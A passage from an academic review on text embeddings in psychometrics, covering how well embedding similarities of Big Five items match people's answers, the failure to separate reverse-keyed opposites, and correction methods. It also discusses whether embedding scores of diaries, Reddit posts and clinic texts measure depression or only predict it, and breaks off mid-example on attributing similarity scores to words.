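Yanitski and Westbury ran a larger test with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an open model that produces embeddings with 4,096 coordinates and had not been trained on questionnaire answers. They embedded the 50 items of a Big Five personality inventory, which has ten items each for extraversion, neuroticism, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. They then compared the cosine similarities of all 1,225 pairs of items with the answers of 874,434 people who had filled in the inventory online.

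The correlation between similarity of wording and similarity of answers was .46, with a 95% interval from .34 to .58. Wording, as this model represents it, therefore accounts for about 21% of the variance in the correlations between items.

Yanitski and Westbury also used factor analysis to compare the cosines with the correlations between answers. Factor analysis looks for groups of items that go together and treats each group as the expression of one underlying dimension, called a factor. An item's loading measures how strongly it reflects a factor. Psychologists normally run factor analysis on the correlations, but they also ran it on the cosines, which they call semantic factor analysis. They measured how well the two sets of factors matched with a congruence coefficient, which equals 1 when the loadings have the same pattern. By convention, values from .85 to .94 count as fair. The coefficient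 was .92 for openness, .84 for conscientiousness, .80 for neuroticism, .64 for extraversion and .52 for agreeableness.

The weak results have a fairly clear source. People's answers separated all five traits, but the embeddings divided most of the extraversion items and half of the agreeableness items between two mixed factors. One contains seven items about being sociable and warm, which English describes in overlapping words. The other contains ten items from four traits, including "I don't talk a lot", "I am not really interested in others" and "I am not interested in abstract ideas". These items all describe the lack of something.

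Theory also partly guided the semantic analysis. Of five rules for choosing the number of factors, two gave five factors, two gave six and one gave two. With two smaller models from the same family, the most common result was six. Yanitski and Westbury preferred the largest model because two of the main rules then both gave the expected five. The model's training data may also have included this inventory, since public websites list the items with the traits they measure. However, if the model had simply memorised those lists, it should have kept extraversion and agreeableness apart.

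All ten items in the mixed factor are among the inventory's 18 reverse-keyed items, for which agreement indicates less of the trait. Sorting the item pairs by trait and keying shows information the embeddings don't capture.

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Average cosine | Average correlation of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same keying | 115 | .71 | .39 |
| Same trait, opposite keying | 110 | .58 | −.34 |
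| Different traits | 1,000 | .57 | .02 |

People answered all 110 pairs of opposite items in opposite ways, but in the embeddings these pairs were about as similar as unrelated items. The two similarities were .58 and .57, and the interval for their difference includes zero.

### Why opposites look alike

In Hommel and Arslan's example from a widely used encoder, "I am the life of the party" had a cosine similarity of .35 with its opposite, "I keep in the background", and .32 with "I make friends easily", which describes the same sort of person. The component that all embeddings share raises both values, so it can't explain why the opposite scored as high as the compatible item.

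The averages in the table suggest an explanation. Suppose every pair of items gets a basic similarity $G$, pairs about the same trait get an extra $T$, and the position on the trait adds $P$ when two items agree and subtracts $P$ when they are opposed. Then

$$G=.57,\qquad G+T+P=.71,\qquad G+T-P=.58$$

which gives $T=.075$ and $P=.065$. On these assumptions, the embeddings do register that "I am the life of the party" and "I keep in the background" are opposed, but this lowers the cosine by about as much as the shared topic raises it. The result looks like no relation at all. Real items aren't this tidy (the factor made up of "lacking" items shows that reverse-keyed items for different traits also attract one another), so the numbers are only a rough guide.

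A cosine is therefore better at showing whether two items concern the same trait than whether they are keyed in the same direction. Yanitski and Westbury's cosines correlated .53 with the absolute correlations between answers and .46 with the signed correlations. Wulff and Mata used absolute correlations from the start, as a measure of relatedness.

Part of the problem is that recent encoders still handle negation poorly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" get high cosines. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a more surprising example from an encoder called SONAR. Two long sentences about scholarship funding differed only in whether the money "may" or "may very well" be available, and their cosine was .96. Negating one of them raised it to .98. A single example doesn't show how often this happens,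 but it shows that negating a long sentence doesn't always lower its cosine with a similar one.

*Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) tested Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the model from the Big Five study, on document search. The benchmark takes document collections in which the search results should cover a list of facts, then adds rewritten documents that negate some of those facts. The share of facts covered by the top 20 results fell by .07 to .25 across six collections. Part of this drop is built into the test, because the negated facts are added to the list while the number of results stays at 20. BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, lost .05 to .23 and did not lose more than the embedding model in any collection, so the embeddings were no more robust to negation than keyword matching on this task.

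Encoders do represent "not" in the embedding, and the failure comes from how the similarity score uses it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined text encoders from models that match images with captions, and subtracted the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" for many concepts. The difference was about 31% as long as an embedding and pointed in a similar direction across concepts, with an average cosine of .62 between the differences. But two vectors of length 1 that lie .31 apart still have a cosine of $1-.31^2/2$, or .95. If Qwen3 behaves similarly, a common "not" direction would also help explain why "not interested in others" and "not interested in abstract ideas" ended up in one factor.

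Many opposites contain no negation, though. "I keep in the background" and "I insult people" are both reverse-keyed. So is "I am relaxed most of the time", an item for low neuroticism, which was closer to the average extraversion item (.72) than to the average neuroticism item (.69). Yanitski and Westbury also scored the items along the difference between the embeddings of "anxious" and "calm", scaled so that "anxious" is 0 and "calm" is 1. The same item scored .82, the closest to the calm end of all 50, while several forward-keyed neuroticism items scored between .28 and .42. An embedding can therefore contain a distinction that the cosine between items doesn't show.

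### Putting the minus sign back

Researchers have tried several ways to make embeddings reflect that two items are opposites. The most obvious is to copy how psychologists score reverse-keyed items. On a scale from 1 to 5, they replace an answer $x$ to such an item with $6-x$, after which all items for a trait should correlate positively. Guenole and colleagues (2025) multiplied the embedding of each reverse-keyed item by −1, which looks equivalent.

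Multiplying a reverse-keyed item's embedding by −1 is not equivalent to reverse-scoring its answers. An embedding can be written as the sum of a part common to all sentences, a topic and a position on the trait, $g+t+p$. The opposite statement on the same topic would be roughly $g+t-p$, but multiplying by −1 gives $-g-t-p$, which also reverses the topic and the common part. In the Big Five inventory there are 32 × 18, or 576, pairs of a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item. All of them had positive cosines, so flipping made all 576 negative, including 466 pairs that concern different traits and have little to do with each other. Agreement with people's raw answers hardly changed, going from .456 to .444. Agreement with reverse-scored answers, which is the fairer comparison because both sides then use the scoring key, fell from .434 to .137. Reverse-scoring makes the answers to opposite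 items correlate positively, while flipping gives their embeddings an average cosine of −.58.

Flipping makes more sense if the flipped items are averaged with the others, as Hommel and Arslan did for their scale-level predictions. The average then resembles the direction used by an anchored score (presence minus absence), and part of $g$ cancels. Guenole and colleagues also averaged items within narrow facets of each trait, with mixed results. Flipping improved the recovery of factors in one large personality inventory, but in another it recovered them less well than the alternatives did and consistently missed the emotionality factor.

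Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, propose SQuID ("Survey and Questionnaire Item Embeddings Differentials"), a method that needs no scoring key. It subtracts the average embedding of a questionnaire's items from each item's embedding, much as Liu and Shu did with stories. They tested it mainly on a 57-item questionnaire of human values, in which values such as conformity and self-direction are expected to oppose each other. With the best of five encoders, the similarities between 19 value dimensions correlated .74 with those in people's answers, pooled over 49 countries. On three personality inventories, SQuID greatly widened the range of similarities, by 262% on average for one of them.

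A wider range with negative values is weak evidence that the method has found the opposites, because subtracting the mean always produces negative values. If $d_i$ is what remains of item $i$, the remainders sum to zero, and

$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_i d_i\Big\rVert^2=\sum_i\lVert d_i\rVert^2+2\sum_{i<j}d_i\cdot d_j$$

The squared lengths are positive, so the products between pairs must be negative on balance, whatever the items are about. Which pairs become negative matters more than the fact that some do. A rough calculation from the averages in the table gives cosines after subtraction of about .29 for items with the same trait and keying, −.03 for opposites and −.05 for unrelated items. Subtraction lowers the products for all three kinds of pair by the same amount, so opposites remain about as similar to each other as unrelated items are.

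Yanitski and Westbury's measurements fit this. SQuID raised the agreement with raw answers only from .456 to .490. Agreement was higher (.567) with reverse-scored answers, in which opposites should correlate positively. Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that reverse-keyed items need further work, and suggest subtracting separate averages for regular and reverse-keyed items.

SQuID also makes factor analysis difficult. A standard index of a matrix's suitability for it, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from .971 to .022. Yanitski and Westbury suspect that subtraction removes the shared variance on which factors depend. Subtraction also makes the remainders sum to zero, so any two are perfectly negatively correlated when the other 48 are held constant, and such extreme partial correlations lower the index.

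A different approach is to train the encoder on contradictions. Hommel and Arslan retrained theirs on about 570,000 labelled sentence pairs of the kind used to train Sentence-BERT, but set negative target similarities for the contradictions. They then trained it further on correlations between survey items. The .59 and .84 reported above come from this model. The bias towards positive values shrank, but the model still predicted positive correlations for 67% of item pairs, compared with 59% in people's answers. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* similarly fine-tunes encoders on sentence triples obtained from a large language model. These triples cover hedged statements as well as negation.

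A cross-encoder reads both items together instead of comparing their embeddings. It estimates the probability that one item implies the other and the probability that one contradicts the other. Subtracting the second from the first gives a score between −1 and 1. "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot", whose embeddings had a cosine of .63, scored −1.00. Across all pairs, these scores agreed with raw answers at .561, better than any version of the embeddings.

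But contradiction isn't the same as correlation. "I always go to parties", "I sometimes go to parties" and "I never go to parties" all contradict one another, so each pair could score −1, but three variables can't all correlate at −1 with each other. The cross-encoder's scores for the 50 items were inconsistent in this way, so Yanitski and Westbury had to adjust them before running a factor analysis. The resulting factors matched the factors found in people's answers worst of all. A cross-encoder also produces no vector for a single item, so researchers can't use it to compute a centroid or a construct direction.

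| Method | Agreement with raw answers | Agreement with reverse-scored answers | Average congruence of factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | .456 | .434 | .744 |
| Multiplying by −1 | .444 | .137 | .450 |
| Subtracting the mean (SQuID) | .490 | .567 | .622 |
| Cross-encoder | .561 | .063 | .286 |

These results come from one inventory, and Yanitski and Westbury warn that differences of a few hundredths may mean nothing. No method is best in every column. For factor analysis, they recommend using the cosines unchanged.

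The last option is to reword reverse-keyed items before embedding them. Jung and Seo (2025) changed "I don't talk a lot" to "I talk a lot", for example, and built a 30-item version of the Big Five inventory that performed about as well as short forms based on people's answers. In *Discovering Semantic Structures in Psychological Scales*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also reword these items, then cluster the embeddings and keep the most typical items of each cluster. This shortened three questionnaires by 60.5% on average with acceptable psychometric properties. Both results come from the whole procedure, so they don't show how much the rewording contributed. Jung and Seo also acknowledge that rewording may change what an item means. Someone who disagrees with "I don't talk a lot" might not agree with "I talk a lot". Rewording also depends on a scoring key, which doesn't exist for what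 people write in their own words.

### When wording and answers disagree

A mismatch between embeddings and answers may reveal something about people. Yanitski and Westbury describe a study by Kojima and colleagues (2026) of 145 psychiatric symptom items in Japanese. Insomnia and physical symptoms formed one factor in people's answers but not in the embeddings. A plausible reason is that the same person often has both, perhaps through some bodily cause, even though people describe a sleepless night and an aching back in different words. Representing the items' meaning better might not close this gap, because the two kinds of symptom aren't connected by meaning.

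Symptoms can also cause one another. In an example that Yanitski and Westbury take from Borsboom, a panic attack leads to worry about further attacks, and the worry leads to avoidance. Answers to items about these three symptoms would correlate even if the items' wording had little in common. Yanitski and Westbury therefore predict that similar wording will be a weaker guide to similar answers for disorders whose symptoms cause one another than for traits with a single common cause. Nobody has yet tested this systematically.

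Kojima and colleagues also found a general factor, on which every item loaded, that was nearly identical in the two analyses, with a congruence of .97. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because congruence is high whenever all the loadings are positive and of similar size. Two unrelated sets of loadings, each spread evenly between .4 and .8, would have a congruence of about .96. Embeddings will nearly always produce a general factor because of their shared component, so the narrower factors, which diverged, provide a better test. When Kojima and colleagues used the loadings to weight people's answers and predict lifetime diagnoses, loadings from answers predicted better than loadings from text, at least for the general factor.

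Yanitski and Westbury list three possible reasons for a mismatch: the items may be ambiguous, people may answer for reasons the wording doesn't state, or the construct may be organised differently in behaviour than in language. Another possible reason is that the embedding model got the meaning wrong. The largest mismatch in their study is of this kind. "I am the life of the party" and "I keep in the background" are clearly opposed in meaning, and people's answers to them are opposed too, so the mismatch is evidence about the encoder and adds nothing new about extraversion. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about people from a mismatch should first check that it also appears with other encoders and isn't due to reverse-keyed items.

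If a factor structure fits the embeddings of questionnaire items, it seems likely to fit people's answers too, but a poor fit to the embeddings is a less reliable guide. Feraco and Toffalini (2025) tested possible factor structures for a character-strengths inventory on both the embeddings and the answers of 31,697 people. Every structure that fitted the embeddings also fitted the answers, but so did about half of those that did not fit the embeddings.

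### Are questionnaires measuring anything but wording?

Uher (2025), in *Statistics is not measurement*, rejects the standard used so far in this section, which is to judge embeddings against people's answers. Uher argues that rating scales collect people's judgements of verbal statements, and that psychologists commit their "cardinal error" when they treat those judgements as measurements of what the statements describe. If wording predicts answers, it may be because respondents are using their knowledge of the language. On a long questionnaire with many similar items, they may notice the repetition and answer by similarity of meaning instead of thinking about their own behaviour each time.

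Uher has two kinds of evidence, the first of which is about how people read items. When 112 participants explained what the item "tends to find fault with others" meant to them, their accounts differed widely. Some thought of condescending people, and others of picky and rigid people, people with low self-esteem, or upright perfectionists. Participants considered about two meanings each on average, and none considered the whole range. An embedding model gives the item a single vector, which can't represent how each person read it.

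More damaging evidence comes from studies that compared ratings with direct observation. Researchers recorded how often individuals performed related behaviours, such as different acts of aggression, and found that these behaviours correlated only weakly or moderately. But ratings of the same individuals on items describing those behaviours were consistent with one another, as the meanings of the words would suggest. At least in these cases, the ratings matched the meanings of the items more closely than they matched the observed behaviour.

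Yanitski and Westbury agree that comparing the wording of items with people's answers can't show how the answers relate to the phenomena described, and they insist that nobody should report a match between the two as a validity coefficient. But they argue that the structure of the wording is worth studying in its own right, and that comparing it with the answers tests the part of Uher's critique that concerns how closely answers follow the meaning of the items. They also argue, in line with Cronbach and Meehl's network view, that a construct is partly defined by how the meanings of its items relate to each other, so a match between wording and answers is some evidence about the construct. Someone who holds the causal view of validity would reject that definition.

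The correlation of .46 doesn't show how far Uher is right. Much of the shortfall comes from opposites, whose meaning is clear to respondents but which the cosine doesn't capture well. So although most of the variation in answers is unexplained, this needn't mean that people respond to much more than wording. The cross-encoder, which handles contradiction better, reached .561. A model that understood the items as well as people do might reach more, so neither number is an upper limit on the influence of wording. The Japanese symptom study is better evidence against the extreme version of the critique, because knowledge of the language alone would hardly lead people to report insomnia and physical complaints together.

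Showing that questionnaire scores predict diagnoses would not refute Uher either. Uher accepts that rating scales have predictive power and denies only that this justifies conclusions about the phenomena themselves. As a remedy, Uher proposes using artificial intelligence to analyse what people say in their own words, without fixed items or answer categories.

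## Do embedding scores of people's own writing measure depression or only predict it?

Uher's remedy is to analyse what people say in their own words. Researchers do something close to this when they apply embedding scores to diaries, posts or interviews. These scores agree to some extent with depression questionnaires, but a score can do that, and even predict a diagnosis, without measuring depression.

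### Adding gender to a depression scale

Depression is more common among women than among men, so a questionnaire that gave women extra points would predict diagnoses better. Plank and colleagues use this example to distinguish prediction from measurement. The extra points would make the questionnaire a worse measure, because a man and a woman with identical symptoms would get different scores. They would also bias any study that used the questionnaire to test whether women are more depressed, because they would raise women's scores regardless of symptoms.

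A supervised score may contain such an item without anyone noticing. The regression uses whatever in the embedding helps it predict the questionnaire score, and people's writing contains clues to their age, gender, income and education, all of which are related to depression. Borsboom warned against choosing test items by how well they predict an outcome. Items that reflect a single attribute overlap, so a second item about sadness adds little to a prediction that already uses the first, whereas an item about gender adds something new. Correlations with diagnoses or other depression questionnaires wouldn't expose the problem, because the clues to gender raise those correlations too. *Reflections on the nature of measurement in language-based automated assessments* (2022) argues more broadly that clinical research on language has concentrated on accuracy in predicting a diagnosis or test result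 and given too little attention to which analyses correspond to the mental function of interest.

A clinic that only wants to find people at risk can use any information that helps, as Plank and colleagues accept. But when researchers compare groups or test theories about depression, it matters whether the scores measure depression or only predict it.

Item-centroid and anchored scores look safer, since a questionnaire's wording fixes their direction before anyone sees data about people. But that wording may miss how people talk about depression online, where some write "sewer slide" for suicide to get past content filters. The encoder may also have learned from its training texts to place a woman's account of her week closer to statements of depression than a man's, in which case gender would affect the score, as it does with the gender item.

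### Three kinds of writing

A working draft by Plank and colleagues compares these scores on three collections of text. The first contains 500 descriptions of depression, averaging 55 words, by people recruited on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The descriptions come from *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry* (Gu, Kjell and colleagues, 2025), which asked people about their depression and worry and varied how freely they could answer. The participants also completed the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire.

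The second collection covers 80 Reddit users, who wrote an average of 345 posts and nearly 20,000 words each on topics they chose themselves. The third comes from 601 outpatients of a German university clinic, who answered intake questions about how their problems had developed, other sources of stress, their physical symptoms and the areas of life affected. Their answers totaled 84 words per person on average. Both groups completed the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI), the questionnaire Plank and colleagues used to build the item-centroid and anchored scores.

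The table shows each score's correlation with people's questionnaire results. Partial least squares is a second kind of supervised score. In the version used here, it weights each coordinate of the embedding in proportion to that coordinate's correlation with the questionnaire. Both supervised scores were computed only for people left out of the fitting.

| Score | Symptom descriptions (500) | Reddit users (80) | Clinic intake texts (601) |
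|---|---|---|---|
| Item-centroid | .43 | .31 | .17 |
| Anchored | .64 | .36 | .14 |
| Ridge regression | .69 | .15 | .26 |
| Partial least squares | .68 | .26 | .27 |

The kind of writing affected how well scores could be predicted more than the method did. Ridge regression accounted for 48% of the variance in questionnaire scores when people described their symptoms, but no method accounted for more than about 7% among clinic patients. A narrower range of depression among the patients can't explain why their scores were predicted less well than the Reddit users' scores, because BDI scores were about equally spread in the two groups (standard deviations of 12.7 and 12.6).

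The estimates in the middle column are imprecise because they come from only 80 Reddit users. The 95% interval around the anchored score's .36 is about .15 to .54. Ridge regression did worst in that column, which is unsurprising because it fit 1,024 coefficients to 64 people at a time.

Correlations within each collection also fail to show whether scores can be compared between collections. According to the BDI, the Reddit users were more depressed than the patients (an average of 28.4 versus 23.5), yet they had lower average item-centroid scores (.77 versus .83) and anchored scores (.02 versus .09). A researcher who had only the text scores would have ranked the two groups the wrong way round. Part of the difference may come from language, since the patients wrote in German and Plank and colleagues compared their texts with German items. But most Reddit posts aren't about the writer's mood,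 which lowers their similarity to the items however depressed the writer is. The reversed ranking conflicts with Plank and colleagues' recommendation of item-centroid scores for comparing populations and settings.

### What anchoring removes

Teitelbaum and Simchon call the shared style of questionnaire items "questionnaire-ness". Plank and colleagues suggest that this style explains at least part of why the item-centroid score fell from .43 to .17. People who describe their symptoms write sentences much like the items, but a patient explaining how the trouble began may tell a story about a divorce and a lost job.

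Anchoring is meant to remove this style, but it helped most with symptom descriptions, which already read like questionnaire items, raising the correlation from .43 to .64. It made no reliable difference for the Reddit users (.31 and .36) or the patients (.17 and .14), whose stories one would expect it to help most.

A better explanation may be that anchoring also removes the topic and leaves only the writer's position on it. In the symptom descriptions, everyone writes about depression and many write that they don't have it, so the writers differ mainly in their position. In the clinic, hardly anyone has a reason to write "I am not depressed". A patient with panic attacks writes about panic attacks. Whether a patient mentions sadness or exhaustion at all is therefore informative, and anchoring removes that information.

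Plank and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their results by diagnosis fit it. Patients whose main diagnosis was a depressive disorder had item-centroid scores .41 standard deviations higher than other patients did. The difference in anchored scores was .12 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance.

Another of their tests supports the idea that similarity to the items largely reflects topic. It uses about 11,000 Reddit sentences that raters had marked as relevant or irrelevant to one of the 21 BDI symptoms. A classifier had to tell the two kinds apart using each sentence's similarity to the average presence item and the average absence item. Its accuracy averaged .68, where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and ranged from .57 for irritability to .77 for feeling punished. The raters counted a sentence as relevant even if the writer denied having the symptom,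 so a classifier could do well on this test without detecting whether anyone was depressed.

The absence items may also introduce a nuisance attribute, negation. In the code that Plank and colleagues published, 16 of the 21 English absence items contain a negation, as in "I do not feel sad", compared with five of the presence items. The German versions have nearly the same imbalance, 16 to six. The anchored direction therefore probably points partly away from negation in general. When people answer whether they have been depressed, "not" usually means that they are well, but in a patient's "I can't sleep and I'm not coping at work" it means the opposite. Absence items such as "I wake up rested" would avoid the imbalance, although someone would have to write and validate them.

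Single-word anchors have a different style problem, and a separate study of depression and worry gives a rather extreme example.

### Depression and worry in single words and whole paragraphs

Luongo and colleagues analysed answers from 145 people recruited on Prolific in January 2024. Two weeks later, 122 of them took part again. The participants answered questions such as "Over the last two weeks, have you been depressed or not?" by selecting words from a list or by writing their own words, phrases or a paragraph. They also completed two depression questionnaires, the PHQ-9 and the CES-D, and two for anxiety and worry.

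Luongo and colleagues use anchored scores, although they don't call them that. For depression, they tried three sets of anchors: single words such as "happy" and "sad", the items of the CES-D, and the items of a scale by Zung. They reversed signs where necessary so that a positive correlation means agreement. For paragraphs, they either embedded the whole text or scored each sentence and averaged the results.

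| Form of answer | Single-word anchors | CES-D anchors | Zung anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected words | .87 | .84 | .82 |
| Own words | .74 | .81 | .75 |
| Phrases | .72 | .81 | .78 |
| Paragraph, embedded whole | .13 | .59 | .57 |
| Paragraph, average of sentences | .50 | .79 | .73 |

These are correlations with the CES-D, divided by the square root of that questionnaire's reliability to correct for its measurement error. If the reliability is .9, an observed correlation of .80 becomes .84, so the figures are somewhat higher than they would be in Plank and colleagues' table. The pooled analysis covers 247 observations and counts most participants twice, but separate analyses of the two occasions gave similar results.

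Anchors work best on text that has the same form as they do. Single-word anchors worked slightly better than questionnaire items when people selected words, but barely worked when people wrote paragraphs. Splitting the paragraphs into sentences recovered much of the loss. Luongo and colleagues attribute this to the mix of feelings in longer texts, which a single embedding blurs together. Reliability, which they checked by comparing the odd-numbered and even-numbered parts of each answer, showed the same pattern. With single-word anchors, it was .89 for selected words and .21 for whole paragraphs, so the scores for two halves of one person's paragraph barely agreed.

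The pattern for worry was similar but weaker. Correlations with the two anxiety and worry questionnaires reached .72 and .75 for selected words and ranged from .32 to .61 for whole paragraphs.

None of this shows that the scores are specific to depression. Luongo and colleagues report how the depression scores relate to depression questionnaires and the worry scores to worry questionnaires, but not the cross-correlations that would show whether each score is closer to its own construct. This omission matters more because VADER, a program that uses a word list and a few rules to rate only how positive or negative a text is, did about as well as the embedding scores on words and phrases. The embedding scores were ahead by .22 to .28 on paragraphs, but Luongo and colleagues picked the best anchors and the best way of handling sentences for them, and tried VADER only one way, on the whole text.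 For short answers, at least, the scores may reflect little more than negative feeling.

They also compare the distributions of text scores and questionnaire scores and find them close. But they first rescaled both to the same mean and standard deviation, so the comparison covers only the shapes of the distributions, which could match even if the text scores were unrelated to depression.

The two studies of depression are less independent than they look, because both used data from Gu and colleagues' project. Luongo and colleagues' 145 people were the project's test sample. Plank and colleagues took their 500 symptom descriptions from a public file of the project, which has 500 participants according to its documentation, *dep_wor_data* (2025). That file is too large to be the test sample, but it may be part of the development sample, which had 963 people according to Gu's doctoral thesis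 on the project, *Developing and Validating Language-Based Assessments for Mental Health* (2025). No source documents whether anyone appears in both studies. Either way, the platform and the style of question were the same, so the high correlations in the two studies are evidence about people who answer direct questions about their symptoms, and little evidence about other writing.

### Anxiety, diagnosis and sick leave

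Unlike Luongo and colleagues, Plank and colleagues checked whether their depression scores also track anxiety. For the 500 symptom descriptions, the item-centroid score correlated .43 with the depression questionnaire and .39 with an anxiety questionnaire. The correlations were .64 and .59 for the anchored score, and .69 and .63 for ridge regression. All three differences are statistically significant but small.

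A small gap could occur even if the ridge score reflected only depression, because depressed people tend to be anxious and the two questionnaires correlate .83. Such a score would be expected to correlate .69 × .83, or .57, with the anxiety questionnaire if the depression questionnaire had no measurement error, and about .64 if its reliability were .9. The observed correlation was .63, which fits a pure measure of depression. It also fits a measure of general distress equally well, provided that the depression questionnaire reflects distress slightly better than the anxiety questionnaire does.

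Depression and anxiety are easier to separate in the clinic data, where the scales measuring them correlated only .50. Ridge regression scores correlated .19 with depression and .03 with anxiety, and partial least squares scores correlated .23 and .00. The item-centroid score (.16 and .10) and the anchored score (.11 and .04) didn't reliably distinguish the two. The supervised scores, which can more easily reflect things that merely accompany depression, therefore did better on this test than the scores built from a questionnaire.

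In Gu's thesis, by contrast, the scores that predicted better were worse measures of depression. Supervised scores that combined all four forms of answer correlated .83 with rating scales, more than scores from any single form, but they were worse at distinguishing depression from anxiety. As with the gender item, though less obviously, the additional text improved prediction, but some of what it added was evidently not specific to depression.

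Diagnoses provide a check that doesn't depend on a questionnaire. Clinical psychologists had interviewed the 601 patients, and 49% had a depressive disorder as their main diagnosis. These patients scored .46 standard deviations higher than the rest on ridge regression and .54 higher on partial least squares, in addition to the .41 and .12 already mentioned. With a difference of .54, a randomly chosen patient with a depressive disorder outscores a randomly chosen patient without one about 65% of the time. That is far too little for diagnosing individuals, but the comparison group was seeking treatment for other problems, and such patients are harder to tell apart from depressed patients than healthy people are. The draft's to-do list still includes checking that the analysis identified all the depression diagnoses, so these numbers may change.

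Patients on sick leave didn't score higher than patients who were able to work, whichever method was used. Plank and colleagues treat this as a failed prediction. It could also be mildly reassuring, because a score that reflected employment instead of depression should have differed between these groups. But among the 500 Prolific participants, the scores correlated with the past year's sick days (.12 to .19) and healthcare visits (.14 to .23).

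Gu reports that supervised scores fitted to rating scales correlated more strongly with sick leave and healthcare visits than the rating scales themselves did in nine of twelve comparisons. A noisy copy of a questionnaire shouldn't outperform the original, so the texts must contain something extra that is relevant to these outcomes. That could be severity of depression that the questionnaire misses, or a remark about being off work.

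### Does a score that transfers measure depression?

To distinguish these possibilities, Plank and colleagues propose testing a supervised score on other kinds of writing, where it should still work if it has learned to detect depression itself but fail if it relies on the peculiarities of one collection. They call passing this test domain generalisation, and regard it as necessary but not sufficient for measurement. The table gives the correlations for ridge regression, with each row showing where the regression was fitted.

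| Fitted on | Tested on symptom descriptions | Tested on Reddit users | Tested on clinic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom descriptions | .69 | .37 | .19 |
| Reddit users | .44 | .15 | .07 |
| Clinic texts | .34 | .20 | .26 |

The regression fitted to symptom descriptions transferred best. On the Reddit users, it did better than the regression fitted to Reddit users, which had very little data. Its correlation fell from .69 to .19 in the clinic. Plank and colleagues judge transfer against the questionnaire-based scores for the same texts, which reached only .17 and .14, so by their standard the regression lost nothing. The result is more impressive because the regression learned from English texts and the patients wrote in German.

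A low benchmark is easy to reach, though. The regression fitted in the clinic reached .26 there, so the texts contain predictive information that the transferred score doesn't use. The test was supposed to settle whether this information is about depression or about something that accompanies it in this clinic.

The results in the table vary at least as much across columns as across rows. All three regressions did best on the symptom descriptions, even the one fitted to Reddit users, which scored .15 on Reddit users' writing and .44 on the symptom descriptions. How well a regression appears to transfer therefore depends in large part on how openly the tested texts discuss depression.

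The logic of the test is also open to two objections. Plank and colleagues raise one themselves, which is that confounders present in every group transfer too. For example, a score might depend only on whether the writer is a woman. If gender correlates .2 with depression among Prolific participants, Reddit users and patients, the score will also correlate .2 with depression in all three groups, so it will pass the test perfectly even though it measures only gender.

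The other objection is that a valid score could fail to transfer between settings. Oscar Kjell, a co-author of the manuscript, made this point about an earlier draft in public comments on the annotation site Hypothesis. People may express depression so differently in a clinic interview and on social media that a score which detects it well in one setting does poorly in the other, even if the score hasn't learned any confounder. The current draft concedes that a loss of accuracy can be read either way. But it still says that transfer is necessary for measurement within one setting, which is wrong if Kjell is right.

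Transfer to a new setting is evidence that a score measures depression, but the strength of that evidence depends on which settings are chosen. It is strongest when researchers suspect a particular confounder and that confounder is related to depression differently in the new setting. For example, if women were more depressed in one sample and men in another, a score fitted to the first that relied on gender would predict in the wrong direction in the second. Plank and colleagues didn't choose their collections this way. They rely instead on the further finding that the direction fitted to the symptom descriptions resembles the anchored one.

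Comparing the text scores of men and women who have the same questionnaire score would be a more direct test of whether gender is a confounder. Two of the three collections record gender or sex, but the draft doesn't report this comparison. It would not be conclusive, because men and women may answer questionnaires differently.

### Agreement with the questionnaire behind the score

Both studies build scores from questionnaire items and then compare them with questionnaire results, sometimes from the same questionnaire. Luongo and colleagues test their CES-D anchors against the CES-D, and Plank and colleagues test BDI-based scores against the BDI for the Reddit users and the patients. Agreement with the same questionnaire is partly circular, because a quirk in the items, such as a heavy emphasis on sleep, would affect both the embedding scores and the questionnaire scores.

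Luongo and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much the shared items inflate agreement. If they do, the CES-D anchors should have a larger advantage than other anchors when the outcome is the CES-D. Averaged over six ways of answering and scoring, the CES-D anchors correlated .04 more strongly with the CES-D than with the PHQ-9. The Zung anchors, which come from a different questionnaire, showed the same difference, so the CES-D was apparently easier to predict and the shared items added nothing visible. Plank and colleagues' highest correlations likewise came from the collection with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire they had not used to build the scores.

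Comparing the scores with questionnaires is still circular in a wider sense, because the BDI, the PHQ-9, the CES-D and Zung's scale all come from one tradition of asking people about similar symptoms. Plank and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among such measures doesn't establish that they measure depression itself. When the writing prompt also asks people about their depression, the text is close to another questionnaire with free-form answers. Someone who exaggerates or conceals symptoms will probably do so in both the text and the questionnaire. The diagnoses help with this problem, although a clinical interview also relies heavily on what patients say about themselves.

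An experiment can avoid this circularity by changing people's state and checking whether the score changes too, which is also closer to the causal definition of validity. Gu's thesis reports an experiment on mood that randomly assigned 892 people to a church, a shopping mall or a park, either in person or by video, then had them describe how they felt and complete a standard mood questionnaire. Among those who went in person, a classifier using the descriptions identified the location with an accuracy of .67, on a scale where .5 is chance, compared with .53 for the questionnaire.

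The classifier might have succeeded because people in a park write about trees. This objection applies less to a pleasantness score that researchers had fitted beforehand. Location explained 8.6% of that score's variance, compared with 2.5% for the questionnaire. But words about parks may just sound more pleasant than words about malls. Researchers can't assign people to depression as they can to a location, but they can follow patients through treatment, and Plank and colleagues name treatment outcomes as one of the criteria that future studies should use.

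## Which words make two texts score as similar?

Following patients through treatment could show whether a text score falls as their depression lifts, but not why. Patients might be writing less about hopelessness, or they might have stopped mentioning the clinic. To tell these apart, a researcher has to trace the score back to the words that produced it.

Attribution is the usual way to explain a model that takes one text and returns one number, such as a spam filter. It gives each word a number for its contribution to the output. A similarity score, however, compares two texts, and a word in one text contributes only in combination with words in the other.

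### Why single words are not enough

Imagine a very simple encoder that gives every word a fixed vector and adds the vectors up. Text A has two words, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 2). Text B also has two, with vectors (1, 1) and (0, −1). The embeddings are (1, 2) and (1, 0), and their dot product is 1. Multiplying out the sums splits this score into one contribution for each pair of words:

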